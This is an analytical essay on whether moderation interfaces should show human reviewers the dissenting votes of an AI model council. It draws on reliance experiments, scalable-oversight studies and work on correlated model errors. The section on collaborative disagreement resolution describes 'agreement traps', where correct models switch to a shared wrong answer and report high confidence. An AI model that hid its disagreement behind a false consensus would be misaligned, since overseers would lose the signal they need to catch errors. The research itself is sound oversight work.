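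When both agents gave the same correct answer, teams switched 82% of the time. When the agents disagreed, teams switched only 45% of the time, even if one agent was right. Teams did worst when one agent repeated their own wrong answer and the other had the right one, failing to adopt the correct answer in 64.5% of cases, compared with 3.9% for under-reliance overall. Asch's volunteers also held on to their answers more easily when they had an ally, though their answers were correct. If the moderator misreads a post and one model in five misreads it the same way, showing her that model's vote could lead her to keep her wrong answer.

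Gor and colleagues never hid one agent's answer, so their figures don't measure the effect of showing disagreement, and the questions on which the agents disagreed were probably harder. The overall result also counts against a simple ban on showing disagreement, because the players saw every disagreement, with reasons attached, and still made good use of the agents. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, while someone who picked the correct agent whenever either was right would have scored 77.6%.

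### How often must the verdict be wrong?

Whether showing a dissent helps depends on how often it accompanies a wrong verdict and how strongly people react to it. Lu and colleagues estimated these reactions in an exploratory analysis of their first experiment, which was not among the main tests they had registered in advance. Their regression accounts for differences between participants and between reviews, and gives the log-odds that a participant followed the AI. A log-odds value x corresponds to a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ).

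Take the peers who usually agreed with the AI. For an average participant and an average review, the estimates are as follows.

| | No second opinion | Peer disagrees | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 1.93, or 87% | 1.93 − 1.21 = 0.72, or 67% | 20 points |
| AI is wrong | 1.34, or 79% | 1.34 − 1.14 = 0.20, or 55% | 24 points |

The dissent seems to have pushed people away from the AI about equally whether its prediction was right or wrong. The shift in log-odds was 1.21 for correct predictions and 1.14 for wrong ones. The drop in percentage points was larger for wrong predictions because people started closer to 50%, where a shift of the same size changes the probability more, so the larger drop doesn't show that participants could tell when the dissenter was right.

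Now let w be the chance that the verdict is wrong, given that somebody dissents. On posts with a dissent, showing it changes accuracy by

w × (drop when the verdict is wrong) − (1 − w) × (drop when the verdict is right).

The first term counts the errors that reviewers newly catch, and the second counts the correct verdicts that they newly reject. The result is positive only if

w > (drop when right) ÷ (drop when right + drop when wrong).

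With the unrounded drops, the threshold is 20.1 ÷ (20.1 + 24.3), or about 45%, so showing the dissent helps on balance only if at least that share of verdicts with a dissenting vote are wrong. Lu and colleagues do not calculate this threshold. It is calculated here from their exploratory estimates, and modest errors in either drop would move it by several points.

The dissents in the experiment fell just short. The peers who usually agreed with the AI disagreed with it on 17.8% of its 15 correct predictions and 40% of its 5 wrong ones. That makes about 2.7 reviews on which the dissenter was wrong and 2 on which the dissenter was right, so w was about 43%. The same calculation for all three groups of peers gives:

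| How often the peers agreed with the AI | Threshold for w | Actual w | Estimated change in accuracy on reviews with a dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 45% | 43% | −1 point |
| 50% | 43% | 27% | −6 points |
| 30% | 32% | 26% | −3 points |

The bottom row resembles a council with a contrarian member. These peers disagreed with the AI on about 14 of the 20 reviews, and the AI was right on about 10 of those. The threshold is lower for these peers because their disagreement had a much larger effect when the AI was wrong, but their dissents were mistaken too often for the lower threshold to help. Lu and colleagues point out that someone could supply hostile second opinions to make people distrust a reliable model.

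A lone dissenter among five models would probably sway the moderator less than one person contradicting one AI. That alone would not change the error rate above which showing dissent helps. This threshold depends on the ratio between two drops, one in how often she follows right verdicts and one in how often she follows wrong ones. If the drops are equal, the threshold is 50%. Showing dissent would then help only where the verdict is more likely to be wrong than right, and on such posts the platform would do better to reverse the verdict. On other posts, trusting split verdicts less makes the moderator more accurate only if her own reading of the post leads her to doubt wrong verdicts more than right ones.

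The second experiment gives a similar threshold for AI-labeled opinions from peers who usually agreed. Disagreement lowered the chance of following a correct prediction from 85% to 77%, and a wrong one from 75% to 66%, which puts the threshold at about 46%. The drop for wrong predictions was not statistically significant, so the match with the first experiment may be partly luck.

Some of the under-reliance that Lu and colleagues found may not come from dissent. In the same estimates, an AI-labelled opinion from these peers lowered the log-odds of following the AI's correct predictions by 0.47 when the opinion agreed and by 0.53 when it disagreed. Perhaps participants took any second opinion as a sign that the main AI needed checking. In the car experiment described earlier, however, visible agreement made people less careful, and it isn't clear why the two experiments differ.

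### Accurate councils have more to lose

Lu and colleagues expect second opinions to be more likely to reduce accuracy when the AI is more accurate. The effect on w can be large. With p again standing for the share of verdicts that are right,

w = (1 − p) × (dissent rate on wrong verdicts) ÷ [(1 − p) × (dissent rate on wrong verdicts) + p × (dissent rate on right verdicts)].

Suppose dissent appears on 40% of wrong verdicts and 17.8% of right ones, as it did among the peers who usually agreed, and reviewers react to it as strongly as the participants did.

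| Share of verdicts that are right | w | Change in accuracy on posts with a dissent |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | +7 points |
| 75% | 43% | −1 point |
| 90% | 20% | −11 points |
| 95% | 11% | −15 points |

For the council that is right on 90% of posts, a dissent would appear on a fifth of them, so the loss over all posts would be about 2 points. Showing dissents would avoid a loss only if they were more than seven times as common on wrong verdicts as on right ones, and in the experiment they were a little over twice as common.

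The assumption that reviewers react equally strongly to dissent at every level of council accuracy is probably too pessimistic. A moderator who has learned that the council is nearly always right may disregard a single dissent, which would reduce both the harm from showing dissent and the benefit when the dissenter is right.

A model of advice-taking in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) leads to a similar conclusion from the reviewer's side. It divides her final accuracy into the items that she and the AI both get right at first, those on which only she is right, and those on which only the AI is right. In the terms defined earlier,

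final accuracy = (both right) + (only she is right) × RSR + (only the AI is right) × RAIR.

Suppose she is right on 64% of items without AI, as the workers who judged the film reviews were, and her errors are independent of the AI's. If the AI is right 75% of the time, she alone is right on 16% of items and the AI alone is right on 27%. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the figures are about 6% and 32%. A display that lowers her RAIR by one point would then have to raise her RSR by about five points to break even. *Beyond AI advice* finds that when the AI is more accurate than the person, being generally ready to accept its advice helps, and it helps more when the person is better at telling right advice from wrong.

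The opposite is true for a reviewer who is more accurate than the council. If she is right on 90% of posts and the council on 75%, she is right and the council wrong on about 23% of posts, while the council is right and she is wrong on about 8%. Doubting the council then does little harm to her accuracy. The argument against showing dissent is therefore strongest for reviewers who are less accurate than the council.

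### The time that dissent takes

The extra time in the first film-review experiment seems to have come more from disagreement than from reading another answer. Participants took significantly longer when their second opinions came from peers who disagreed with the AI half the time or more, but not when the peers usually agreed with it.

The slower groups were not significantly more accurate, though their longer decisions might reflect more careful reading. But participants whose peers disagreed most were more confident in their correct decisions than people with no second opinion, and no group became significantly more confident in its errors. That could matter if a platform uses moderators' confidence to decide which posts need another look.

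The time spent reading dissents adds up over a queue. If a moderator handles 400 posts a day, the council splits on 100 of them, and each dissent takes her an extra 15 seconds, she loses 25 minutes, enough to review 50 more posts at 30 seconds each. Reading dissents may be a particularly poor use of time when the vote is nearly even, since Tsuchiya and Baba found no gain in accuracy after 3 to 2 votes.

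Other attempts to make people more careful have had similar drawbacks. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three changes to the advice people received from a language model while answering difficult questions. Highlighting words where the model's uncertainty was high reduced over-reliance but did not improve reliance overall, and it made people spend longer on the advice. Withholding the model's direct answer had the same effects. But on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, a permanent disclaimer improved reliance without adding significant time. The disclaimer did not single out any answer as doubtful, so people had to decide for themselves where to be careful.

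An ideal display would show dissent only when the verdict is wrong, but a platform that could identify wrong verdicts would not need the dissent. Lu and colleagues therefore went on to let participants decide when to request a second opinion.

### When one kind of error costs more

Lu and colleagues accept that second opinions could be desirable where preventing over-reliance is the priority, such as in high-stakes decisions. Accuracy gives every error the same weight. If accepting a wrong verdict does far more damage than rejecting a right one, a platform might reasonably give up some accuracy so that reviewers accept fewer wrong verdicts.

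Let k be the cost of accepting a wrong verdict divided by the cost of rejecting a right one. Each error that the reviewer newly catches is then worth k correct verdicts that she newly rejects, and the threshold becomes

w > (drop when right) ÷ (drop when right + k × drop when wrong).

With the estimates for the peers who usually agreed with the AI, this gives:

| Cost of accepting a wrong verdict, compared with rejecting a right one | Threshold for w |
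|---|---|
| One-fifth | 81% |
| The same | 45% |
| 3 times | 22% |
| 5 times | 14% |
| 10 times | 8% |

In the film-review experiment, where w was 43%, the dissents would have been worth showing if accepting a wrong verdict were only about 10% worse than rejecting a right one. For the council that is right on 90% of posts, where w was 20%, accepting a wrong verdict would have to be more than three times as bad as rejecting a right one.

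High stakes alone don't justify showing a dissent. If both errors are very harmful, k is still close to 1 and the threshold stays near 45%. The expected benefit of showing a dissent must also outweigh the time the moderator spends reading it, which is more likely when the errors it prevents are serious.

In moderation, k also depends on which way the council voted. Suppose a post may contain a threat of violence, and leaving a real threat online does five times as much harm as removing a harmless post. Wrongly accepting a verdict to leave the post up is the more harmful error, so a dissent from that verdict is worth showing when w is above 14%. For a verdict to remove the post, the threshold rises to 81%. The platform would have good reason to show the moderator a lone vote for removal and to hide a lone vote for leaving the post up. It would do the opposite on a post where wrongful removal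 does more harm, such as a news report from a war zone.

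## The case for delaying dissent or showing it on request

A platform has options between showing the moderator every dissent and hiding them all. It could ask her to decide first and reveal the votes afterwards, so that they can't influence her first reading of the post. It could put the votes behind a button, in the hope that she presses it mostly when the verdict is wrong. Or it could have the models discuss their disagreement before she sees anything. All three designs are meant to keep some of the benefit of dissent while making her doubt fewer correct verdicts.

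None of the experiments on these designs compared early with late dissent on the same items. Most of the evidence on timing comes from studies of when people see the verdict or a single AI's advice, rather than when they see dissent.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested when to show AI advice to 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and recorded which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the image. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis, clicked a button to reveal the AI's assessment, and could then revise their answers.

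The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported 71% of the flagged findings as present, while those who diagnosed first reported 65%. When the AI's confidence was just below 60%, the first group reported 20% of findings as present and the second reported 25%. Just above 60%, those figures were 48% and 40%, increases of 28 and 15 percentage points. Since the AI's confidence had hardly changed, the flag itself seems to have strongly influenced the radiologists.

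Diagnosing first therefore reduced anchoring on the AI, but it did so whether the AI was right or wrong. The table gives the radiologists' accuracy on the findings where Fogliato and colleagues expected experts to disagree least.

| | AI shown with the image | AI shown after a first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Taken at face value, the results show that the delay raised accuracy by four percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by two when the AI was right. With effects of that size, a delay improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong on more than a third of findings, and this AI was wrong on about 6%. Across all findings, accuracy was 91% with the AI shown immediately and 90% with the delay. These differences are also small for a study of 19 people.

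The radiologists who diagnosed first seem to have anchored on their own answers instead. They changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's assessment, and switched to its answer in about 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with it. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants also answered first, yet they switched to a unanimous panel's answer in more than half of disagreements. The radiologists had a median of nine years' experience, so they probably had better reason to trust their first reading. If an experienced moderator holds on to her first answer as firmly, seeing the votes afterward will do her little harm, but she will also gain little from a good dissent.

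The delay didn't slow radiologists down, since both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But when they disagreed with the AI, those who had diagnosed first were less likely to say they would ask a colleague for a second opinion. If a platform makes its moderators decide first and then shows the dissent only on request, few of them may ask to see it.

For findings that needed immediate care, the order made almost no difference. Radiologists reported 67% of the flagged ones when they saw the AI's output at once and 65% when it was delayed. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people put more effort into these diagnoses. They made this comparison after seeing the results, so it is only weak evidence that timing matters less when a reviewer knows the stakes are high.

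The AI in this experiment was a small council, because it averaged the estimates of eight neural networks. The radiologists saw only the average, not where the networks disagreed, so the study shows the effect of delaying a verdict but not of delaying dissent.

Earlier experiments with laypeople had mixed results, according to Fogliato and colleagues. *To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 paper by Buçinca and colleagues, found that people relied less on wrong advice if they had to decide before seeing it. Green and Chen found only marginal gains in performance, and an earlier experiment led by Fogliato found neither anchoring nor any difference in performance. Buçinca's paper is part of the research on "cognitive forcing", which means designing interfaces that make people think before they can accept advice. Some of these interfaces show the advice only on request, and others make people wait for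 it. The interfaces reduced reliance on AI and improved performance, but decisions took longer. Lu and colleagues say such interfaces can also increase under-reliance.

### How the verdict shapes the search for evidence

A moderator who has recorded her own answer may still let the verdict influence how she reads everything that follows. She might look through the poster's history for signs of harassment, find an ambiguous joke, and count it as support. Psychologists call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence that fits what one already believes.

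*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of people checking a language model's answers to questions outside their expertise. All the participants gave a first answer before they received any help, so the studies show what happens after people judge first but can't show whether judging first is useful.

In the first study, 192 online participants each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four. After giving a first answer and a probability, half of the participants read two arguments written by a model, one for each option. Everyone then chatted freely with an OpenAI model, which they could ask for its answer, before giving a final answer and probability.

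| | Read both arguments | No arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 73% | 69% |
| Average increase in the odds they gave the model's answer | about 3 times | about 5 times |
| Error in their probabilities (Brier score, lower is better) | 0.376 | 0.329 |

The researchers randomly assigned people to the arguments, so the comparison approximates the effect of showing dissent after a first answer. People who had read the case for both sides moved less towards the model. In an exploratory analysis, they were also more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, with no matching loss on the ones it got right. But they didn't improve significantly more overall than the other group, and their probability estimates were worse. Recchia and colleagues explain the worse estimates by noting that the model was right three times out of four, so people who confidently deferred to it usually scored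 well.

Overall, participants were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. On the 192 questions the model got wrong, participants gave the right answer 72 times. In 20 of those cases, the model had produced arguments for the right answer during the chat, so participants didn't always succeed by catching its mistakes. In another 40, they elicited contradictory responses from the model or combined what they learned by questioning it in different ways.

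A counterargument appeared on every question, as in a debate, so its presence did not indicate that a verdict was wrong. Dissent might have helped more if it had appeared more often beside wrong verdicts than right ones.

In the second study, by Recchia and colleagues, participants saw the AI's answer before they checked it. The 106 freelancers recruited for the study each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave a first probability, read GPT-4's answer and an argument for it, and gave a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. They knew that GPT-4's answers were usually but not always right, and 75% were in fact right, as in the first study. Half the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could investigate to check its answer.

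The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Offering later recruits a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became surer of the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. Participants who had the lists of questions were no more accurate. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without the lists. They moved less towards GPT-4's correct answers, but just as far towards its wrong ones.

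Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer, and they were right 73% of the time. Two scored higher than all 106 participants in the main study, and two scored lower than almost all of them. The group was tiny and researchers did not assign people to it at random, but there is no sign in its results that seeing the verdict before the research helped.

These results favor withholding the verdict until the moderator has finished looking for evidence, and suggest that a dissent shouldn't come much later than the verdict. If she sees "breaks the rule", spends five minutes checking, and only then learns that one model disagreed, she may already have gathered reasons to remove the post. In the first study, people read the case for both sides before the model's own view and were less easily swayed, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show that this order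 was the cause.

Recchia and colleagues cite two earlier papers, both from 2022, on remedies for bias. Rastogi and colleagues modeled biases in AI-assisted decisions mathematically and proposed a strategy against anchoring. A review by Bertrand and colleagues lists proposed remedies for confirmation bias, including showing the AI's prediction later and presenting arguments for the alternatives.

### Showing reviewers only the view they rejected

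Once the moderator has recorded an answer, a platform could show her the dissent if she agrees with the verdict, or the majority's reasons if she sides with the dissenter.

Researchers tried something similar while collecting data for *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). They asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to read pairs of chatbot answers and vote for the better one. Whenever a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, a notice showed GPT-4's judgment and reasons, described only as a judgment that disagreed with the person's choice. The person then either called the judgment reasonable and kept their vote, called it reasonable and changed their vote, or called it wrong.

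People found the model's contrary judgment reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. So in about 41% of cases, they thought the other view was reasonable but kept their own. Zhao and colleagues, who proposed the Language Model Council, cite this finding to support treating a model's disagreement with people as valid dissent.

The result shows that a contrary opinion with reasons can make people reconsider even after they have committed themselves, but not that they were right to do so. The votes were preferences with no agreed correct answer, and no comparison group looked at the pair a second time without seeing GPT-4's opinion. The notice also appeared only when a person disagreed with GPT-4, so every change it produced moved the votes towards GPT-4. In a separate test in the same paper, GPT-4 kept its preference in only 65% of pairs when the researchers swapped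 the order of the two answers, so some of the judgments that changed people's minds might have been reversed if the answers had appeared in the other order.

A council would avoid some of this bias, because it can supply an objection to either answer whenever its members disagree. Seeing the objection might also lead a moderator who first agreed with a wrong majority to change her mind. But she would see only arguments against her own answers, and she might come to doubt good answers as well as bad ones.

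### Letting the reviewer ask

Participants in the first two film-review experiments followed the AI less often when it was wrong than when it was right, so they must have had some sense of when to doubt it. Lu and colleagues hoped to use this by letting people request second opinions. Their third experiment gave 336 new workers the same task. One group saw only the AI's prediction. The other two could also press a button on any review to see another worker's opinion. In one of these groups, the opinions came from peers who usually agreed with the AI, and in the other, from peers who rarely did.

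Having the button significantly raised under-reliance with both sets of peers (d = 0.12 and 0.16), with everyone who had it counted, including those who never used it. Over-reliance seemed to fall, but neither that change nor any change in accuracy was significant. Decisions did not take longer, as they had when second opinions were always shown. Offering second opinions on request therefore increased the rejection of correct predictions about as much as always showing them, with weaker evidence of a benefit.

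The results were more hopeful among people who used the button to ask for an opinion, though only 31 people in the group with agreeable peers (34%) and 44 in the group with contrarian peers (39%) did so. Among the 31, over-reliance was 47%, compared with 61% among similar people who had no button, and under-reliance was not significantly higher. The reported accuracies, 73% for those who used the button and 69% for those without it, imply that under-reliance was about a fifth in both groups. Among the 44 who heard from contrarian peers, over-reliance also fell, but under-reliance rose and accuracy didn't change significantly.

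The people who chose to ask may have already been different from those who never asked. They had less education and less programming knowledge. To account for this, Lu and colleagues used propensity score matching. They used a statistical model to combine each person's age, gender, education, programming knowledge, score on a short test of reflective thinking and other traits into a single number. Then they paired each person who had asked with the person in the control group whose number was closest. The pairs were similar on most of these traits, and a different matching method gave similar results.

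Matching can balance only the traits that researchers measure, and nobody knows which people in the control group would have pressed the button if they had had one. The people who pressed it may simply have read the reviews more carefully. They would then have caught more of the AI's errors without rejecting more of its correct predictions, which is the pattern Lu and colleagues found among the 31. The test of reflective thinking may capture part of this difference, but surely not all of it. The group is also small, and the standard deviations suggest that the analysis counted each decision separately, which would make the fall in over-reliance look more certain than it was.

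Under-reliance rose in the group with agreeable peers as a whole, although two-thirds of its members never saw a second opinion. If it didn't rise among the 31 who asked for one, it must have risen among those who saw only the button. Perhaps being offered a second opinion made them think the first one needed checking. Or perhaps 31 people were too few to reveal a rise.

People were only slightly more likely to request an opinion when the AI was wrong. The 31 participants asked for one on 47% of the reviews that the AI got right and 51% of those it got wrong. Since 5 of the 20 predictions were wrong, 27% of the requests concerned a wrong prediction, compared with the 25% expected if people had asked at random.

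Participants couldn't know whether the peer disagreed until they clicked. If the peers' views on the requested reviews were typical, about 45% of the dissents that these 31 people saw accompanied a wrong prediction. This share is barely higher than when everyone saw every opinion, and is roughly the break-even point. The button therefore did little to select the useful dissents. It mainly reduced the number of dissents each person saw, from nearly five to about two among those who asked and none among the rest.

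A moderator who reads each post carefully might choose better when to ask for the dissent. But a button depends on her noticing that something is wrong, and a reviewer who over-relies on the council is the least likely to notice. Lu and colleagues suggest prompting people to ask, or letting the system decide when to show a second opinion, for example when the AI's reported confidence is low. The platform would also need a label that doesn't reveal whether there was a dissent, such as "See the votes" on every post. A button that says "See the dissent" reveals that there is one, and knowing that may have much of the same effect as seeing it.

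### Settling the dispute before the reviewer sees it

The third design uses the dissent without asking the moderator to judge it. If the models can identify which of them is wrong, their joint answer may help her more than an argument she has no time to follow.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a procedure for two models. Each model gives an answer and an argument. If the answers differ, each looks for the crux, which is the premise or reasoning step where the two arguments diverge. It then reconsiders its confidence and either keeps its answer or adopts the other model's. The discussion ends when the models agree or after five turns, and a judge then reads the transcript and gives a final answer.

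The judge was a small language model, not a person. Jiang and colleagues tested the procedure on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, most at graduate level, on which one model was right and the other wrong. They compared it with a debate, in which each model had to defend its first answer throughout, and with a condition in which the judge read separate arguments that the two models wrote without seeing each other's. This last condition is the closest to showing a reviewer the dissent with its reasons. The table gives accuracy averaged over three sets of questions and two judges.

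| Models | Stronger model alone | Separate arguments | Debate | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.4% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 64.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% |
| Both pairs | 64.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

Discussion clearly beat debate on average. Compared with separate arguments, discussion was 13 points better with one pair of models and about 3 points worse with the other. Using the stronger model's first answer without any discussion would have been slightly more accurate overall, but a platform doesn't always know in advance which model is stronger.

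When the two models agreed, the judge almost always accepted their answer, in 363 of 365 cases with the first pair and in all 242 with the second. Its accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on what the models agreed on. Jiang and colleagues call agreement on a wrong answer an "agreement trap". The accuracy figures imply that this happened in about 40% of the discussions between GPT-4o and Claude. One of the two always started with the right answer, so in each trap that model switched to the wrong one.

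Discussion did the most damage on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test covering more than 100 subjects that even leading models mostly failed. Claude alone was right on 63.6% of the contested questions. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, separate arguments led to the right answer 58.0% of the time, but the discussion did so only 38.6% of the time. A display that left the disagreement unresolved would have preserved many correct answers that the discussion removed.

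Jiang and colleagues found that models usually stated high confidence when they kept or adopted the right answer, but often stated just as much confidence when they kept or adopted the wrong one. A moderator who saw "all models agree, high confidence" would be unable to tell from those words whether the models had agreed on a wrong answer.

A person might resist a false consensus better than this judge did. The small models could answer only about 20% of the questions by themselves, so they could do little but accept what the stronger models agreed on. When Jiang and colleagues compared judges of different ability, discussion beat debate by 6.3 points on average for the weakest, but did slightly worse for the two stronger groups. They think a more capable judge can learn from the conflict itself. A moderator often understands the post as well as the models do, or knows the local slang better,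 so she may be closer to the stronger judges.

She can't use that knowledge if the platform removes the disagreement before she sees the result. Suppose four models classify an insult as breaking the rule, and the fifth correctly identifies it as a quotation from a song. If the fifth changes its vote during discussion, the moderator sees "Breaks the rule, 5 to 0". She might have recognised the song, but nothing prompts her to think of it. The display also makes it look as if the models agreed from the start. Moderators could then trust the result as much as Tsuchiya and Baba's participants trusted unanimous panels, even on posts where the council was least sure. Jiang and colleagues warn that agreement traps could lead people to over-rely on the result.

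Showing a reviewer the whole discussion would let her see the objection and the reasons for it, but the discussion takes time to read, and participants in Lee and Lee's experiment grew more confident as they watched agents change sides. A shorter record might list the vote as 4 to 1 before discussion and 5 to 0 after it. The reviewer would then know that one member had objected, but not why.

While the votes are still hidden, the most useful thing to show the moderator may be the crux, the question that divided the models, such as "Is this insult a quotation?" She would learn where to look without learning what the majority thought. Nobody appears to have tested this. Recchia and colleagues' second study gives a reason for caution, because it gave participants lists of questions, and experts judged that only about 40% of those questions were likely to help a non-expert's research. But the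 participants read the questions after they had seen the model's answer, when they were already inclined to believe it.

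## Does a split vote tell the reviewer that the verdict may be wrong?

Reviewers can gain from seeing a dissent only if dissent is more common on wrong verdicts than on right ones. If one of the five models voted at random, the moderator could learn nothing from its dissents about whether the other four were right. How informative a dissent is depends on how accurate the models are and how often they make the same mistakes. It also depends on whether the post has a right answer, because models may split over a post that would divide people too.

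### If the models make independent errors

Suppose that each model is right with probability p, that the models' errors are independent, and that the two possible answers are equally likely before anyone votes. If m models vote for one answer and k vote for the other, the probability of that vote is proportional to pᵐ(1 − p)ᵏ when the majority is right and to (1 − p)ᵐpᵏ when it is wrong. Dividing one by the other gives

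odds that the majority is right = (p ÷ (1 − p))ᵐ⁻ᵏ.

The odds that the verdict is correct depend only on the winning margin, m − k, so a 4 to 1 vote is as reliable as a 3 to 0 vote. When p is 0.7, each additional vote in the margin multiplies those odds by 7/3.

| Vote | Share of items | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 37% | 93% |
| 2–1 | 63% | 70% |
| 5–0 | 17% | 99% |
| 4–1 | 39% | 93% |
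| 3–2 | 44% | 70% |

A 4 to 1 vote among five models should therefore worry the moderator only a little, while a 3 to 2 vote is no more reliable than a single model. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants, whose advisors were also right 70% of the time, reacted in roughly this way. They lost confidence after 3 to 2 votes but not after 4 to 1 votes.

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the same formula and applies it to 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right on 94% of all items, but on only 84.5% of those where they split 8 to 6. The paper concludes that a participant in an experiment who declines to follow a narrow majority hasn't necessarily misjudged how much to rely on it, even if the majority turns out to be right, because the narrow margin was a reason for doubt. Measures such as RAIR would still count that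 decision against the participant.

At 2 to 1, the verdict is wrong 30% of the time, which is below the break-even rate of about 45% estimated earlier from the film-review experiment. More accurate models would widen the gap. A verdict with a margin of one is right as often as a single model, so its error rate reaches 45% only if each model is right 55% of the time or less. If a council's members are reasonably accurate, equally good and independent, dissent alone would almost never justify the doubt it causes, unless accepting a wrong verdict is worse than rejecting a right one.

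The calculation changes when one answer is more likely from the start. Suppose that only one in five reported posts breaks the rule, and that the models are equally accurate on both kinds of post. The prior odds of a violation are then 1 to 4, and they multiply the odds from the vote. A 2 to 1 vote for removal is right only 37% of the time, while a 2 to 1 vote for leaving the post up is right 90% of the time. Such a platform would do better to require a larger majority for removal than to rely on moderators to notice the problem from the tally.

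### If the models make the same mistakes

A common rule of thumb, which appears in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), treats a unanimous vote by three models as high confidence and a 2 to 1 vote as medium confidence. The rule works well if the models are independent, but that is a strong assumption because language models learn from much of the same text. If they share errors, a unanimous vote is weaker evidence that the verdict is right.

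Suppose that on half of all items, the three models copy one shared answer, which is right 70% of the time. On the other half, they vote independently as before. A unanimous correct vote then has probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7³ = 0.52, and a unanimous wrong vote has probability 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3³ = 0.16. A 2 to 1 vote can occur only when the models vote independently, so its reliability doesn't change.

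| | Independent | Copying on half the items |
|---|---|---|
| 3–0 vote is right | 93% | 76% |
| 2–1 vote is right | 70% | 70% |
| Right verdicts with a dissent | 56% | 30% |
| Wrong verdicts with a dissent | 88% | 37% |

The moderator can now take much less reassurance from a unanimous vote, since it is only six points more reliable than a split one. Showing her minority votes also cannot help with the 63% of wrong verdicts that are unanimous.

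### Nine models and two effective votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far a real council of nine models fell short of independence. The models came from seven developers and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main task, each model read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labeled each item, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. The models judged 1,000 such items, another 1,000 from a different collection, and 1,000 in which they chose the more plausible of two explanations for a story. They also compared 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers.

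To work out how many independent votes a council is worth, Kohli recorded which items each model got wrong and calculated the correlation between the errors of every pair of models. It is 0 if the two models' errors are unrelated and 1 if they fail on exactly the same items. With k models and an average correlation of φ,

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ).

On the main task, φ was 0.391, so the nine models had 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. The other tasks had between 2.0 and 2.5. In the copying example above, φ is 0.5, so the three voters have 1.5 effective votes.

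The council's majority was right on 72.0% of the items in the main task, and its best single member was right on 71.8%. Kohli's simulation of independent voters with the same individual error rates reached about 94%. On the other three tasks, the best model beat the council by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy hardly helped.

Kohli also reports how accurate the verdict was at each level of disagreement, from which one can recover the votes.

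| Vote | Items | Verdict was right | Kohli's prediction for independent voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 319 | 90.9% | 100.0% |
| 8–1 | 178 | 78.7% | 99.9% |
| 7–2 | 132 | 62.9% | 99.1% |
| 6–3 | 144 | 64.6% | 94.4% |
| 5–4 | 116 | 46.6% | 72.1% |

On the remaining 111 items, the models' votes were spread over all three answers.

A split vote did indicate that the verdict was more likely to be wrong. The verdict was wrong on 9% of the unanimous items and 37% of the split ones. When just one of the nine models dissented, it was wrong 21% of the time. In Kohli's simulation of independent voters, the error rate on such items was about 0.1%. The simulation allowed for some items being harder than others, so most of the gap comes from errors that the models share.

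But split votes were too common to be of much use as a warning by themselves. At least one model dissented on 90% of the wrong verdicts and also on 60% of the right ones. Split verdicts were wrong 37% of the time, which is below the break-even rate of about 45%, and counting only splits with at least two dissenters would raise the error rate only to 42%. Among the votes in the table, only the 5 to 4 verdicts were wrong more than 45% of the time. Kohli also drew a third of the items from those that divided people most, so splits may be rarer in an ordinary moderation queue.

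Choosing models from different developers didn't make their errors independent. The two models with the most similar errors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. A council with one model from each developer had fewer effective votes than the full council of nine, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Adding models also helped little, because five models already had 1.96 effective votes on average. If the average error correlation (φ) stays at 0.391, adding more models cannot raise the total above 2.6. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would have between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes.

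### More accurate models can share more of their errors

Several of Kohli's models are no longer among the strongest. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to choose the better of two chatbot answers. Each was right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. Their majority was right 93.3% of the time, whereas the majority of three independent voters, each right 92% of the time, would be right about 98% of the time. Ten judges, made from five smaller open-weight models with two prompts each, were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes but were much less accurate.

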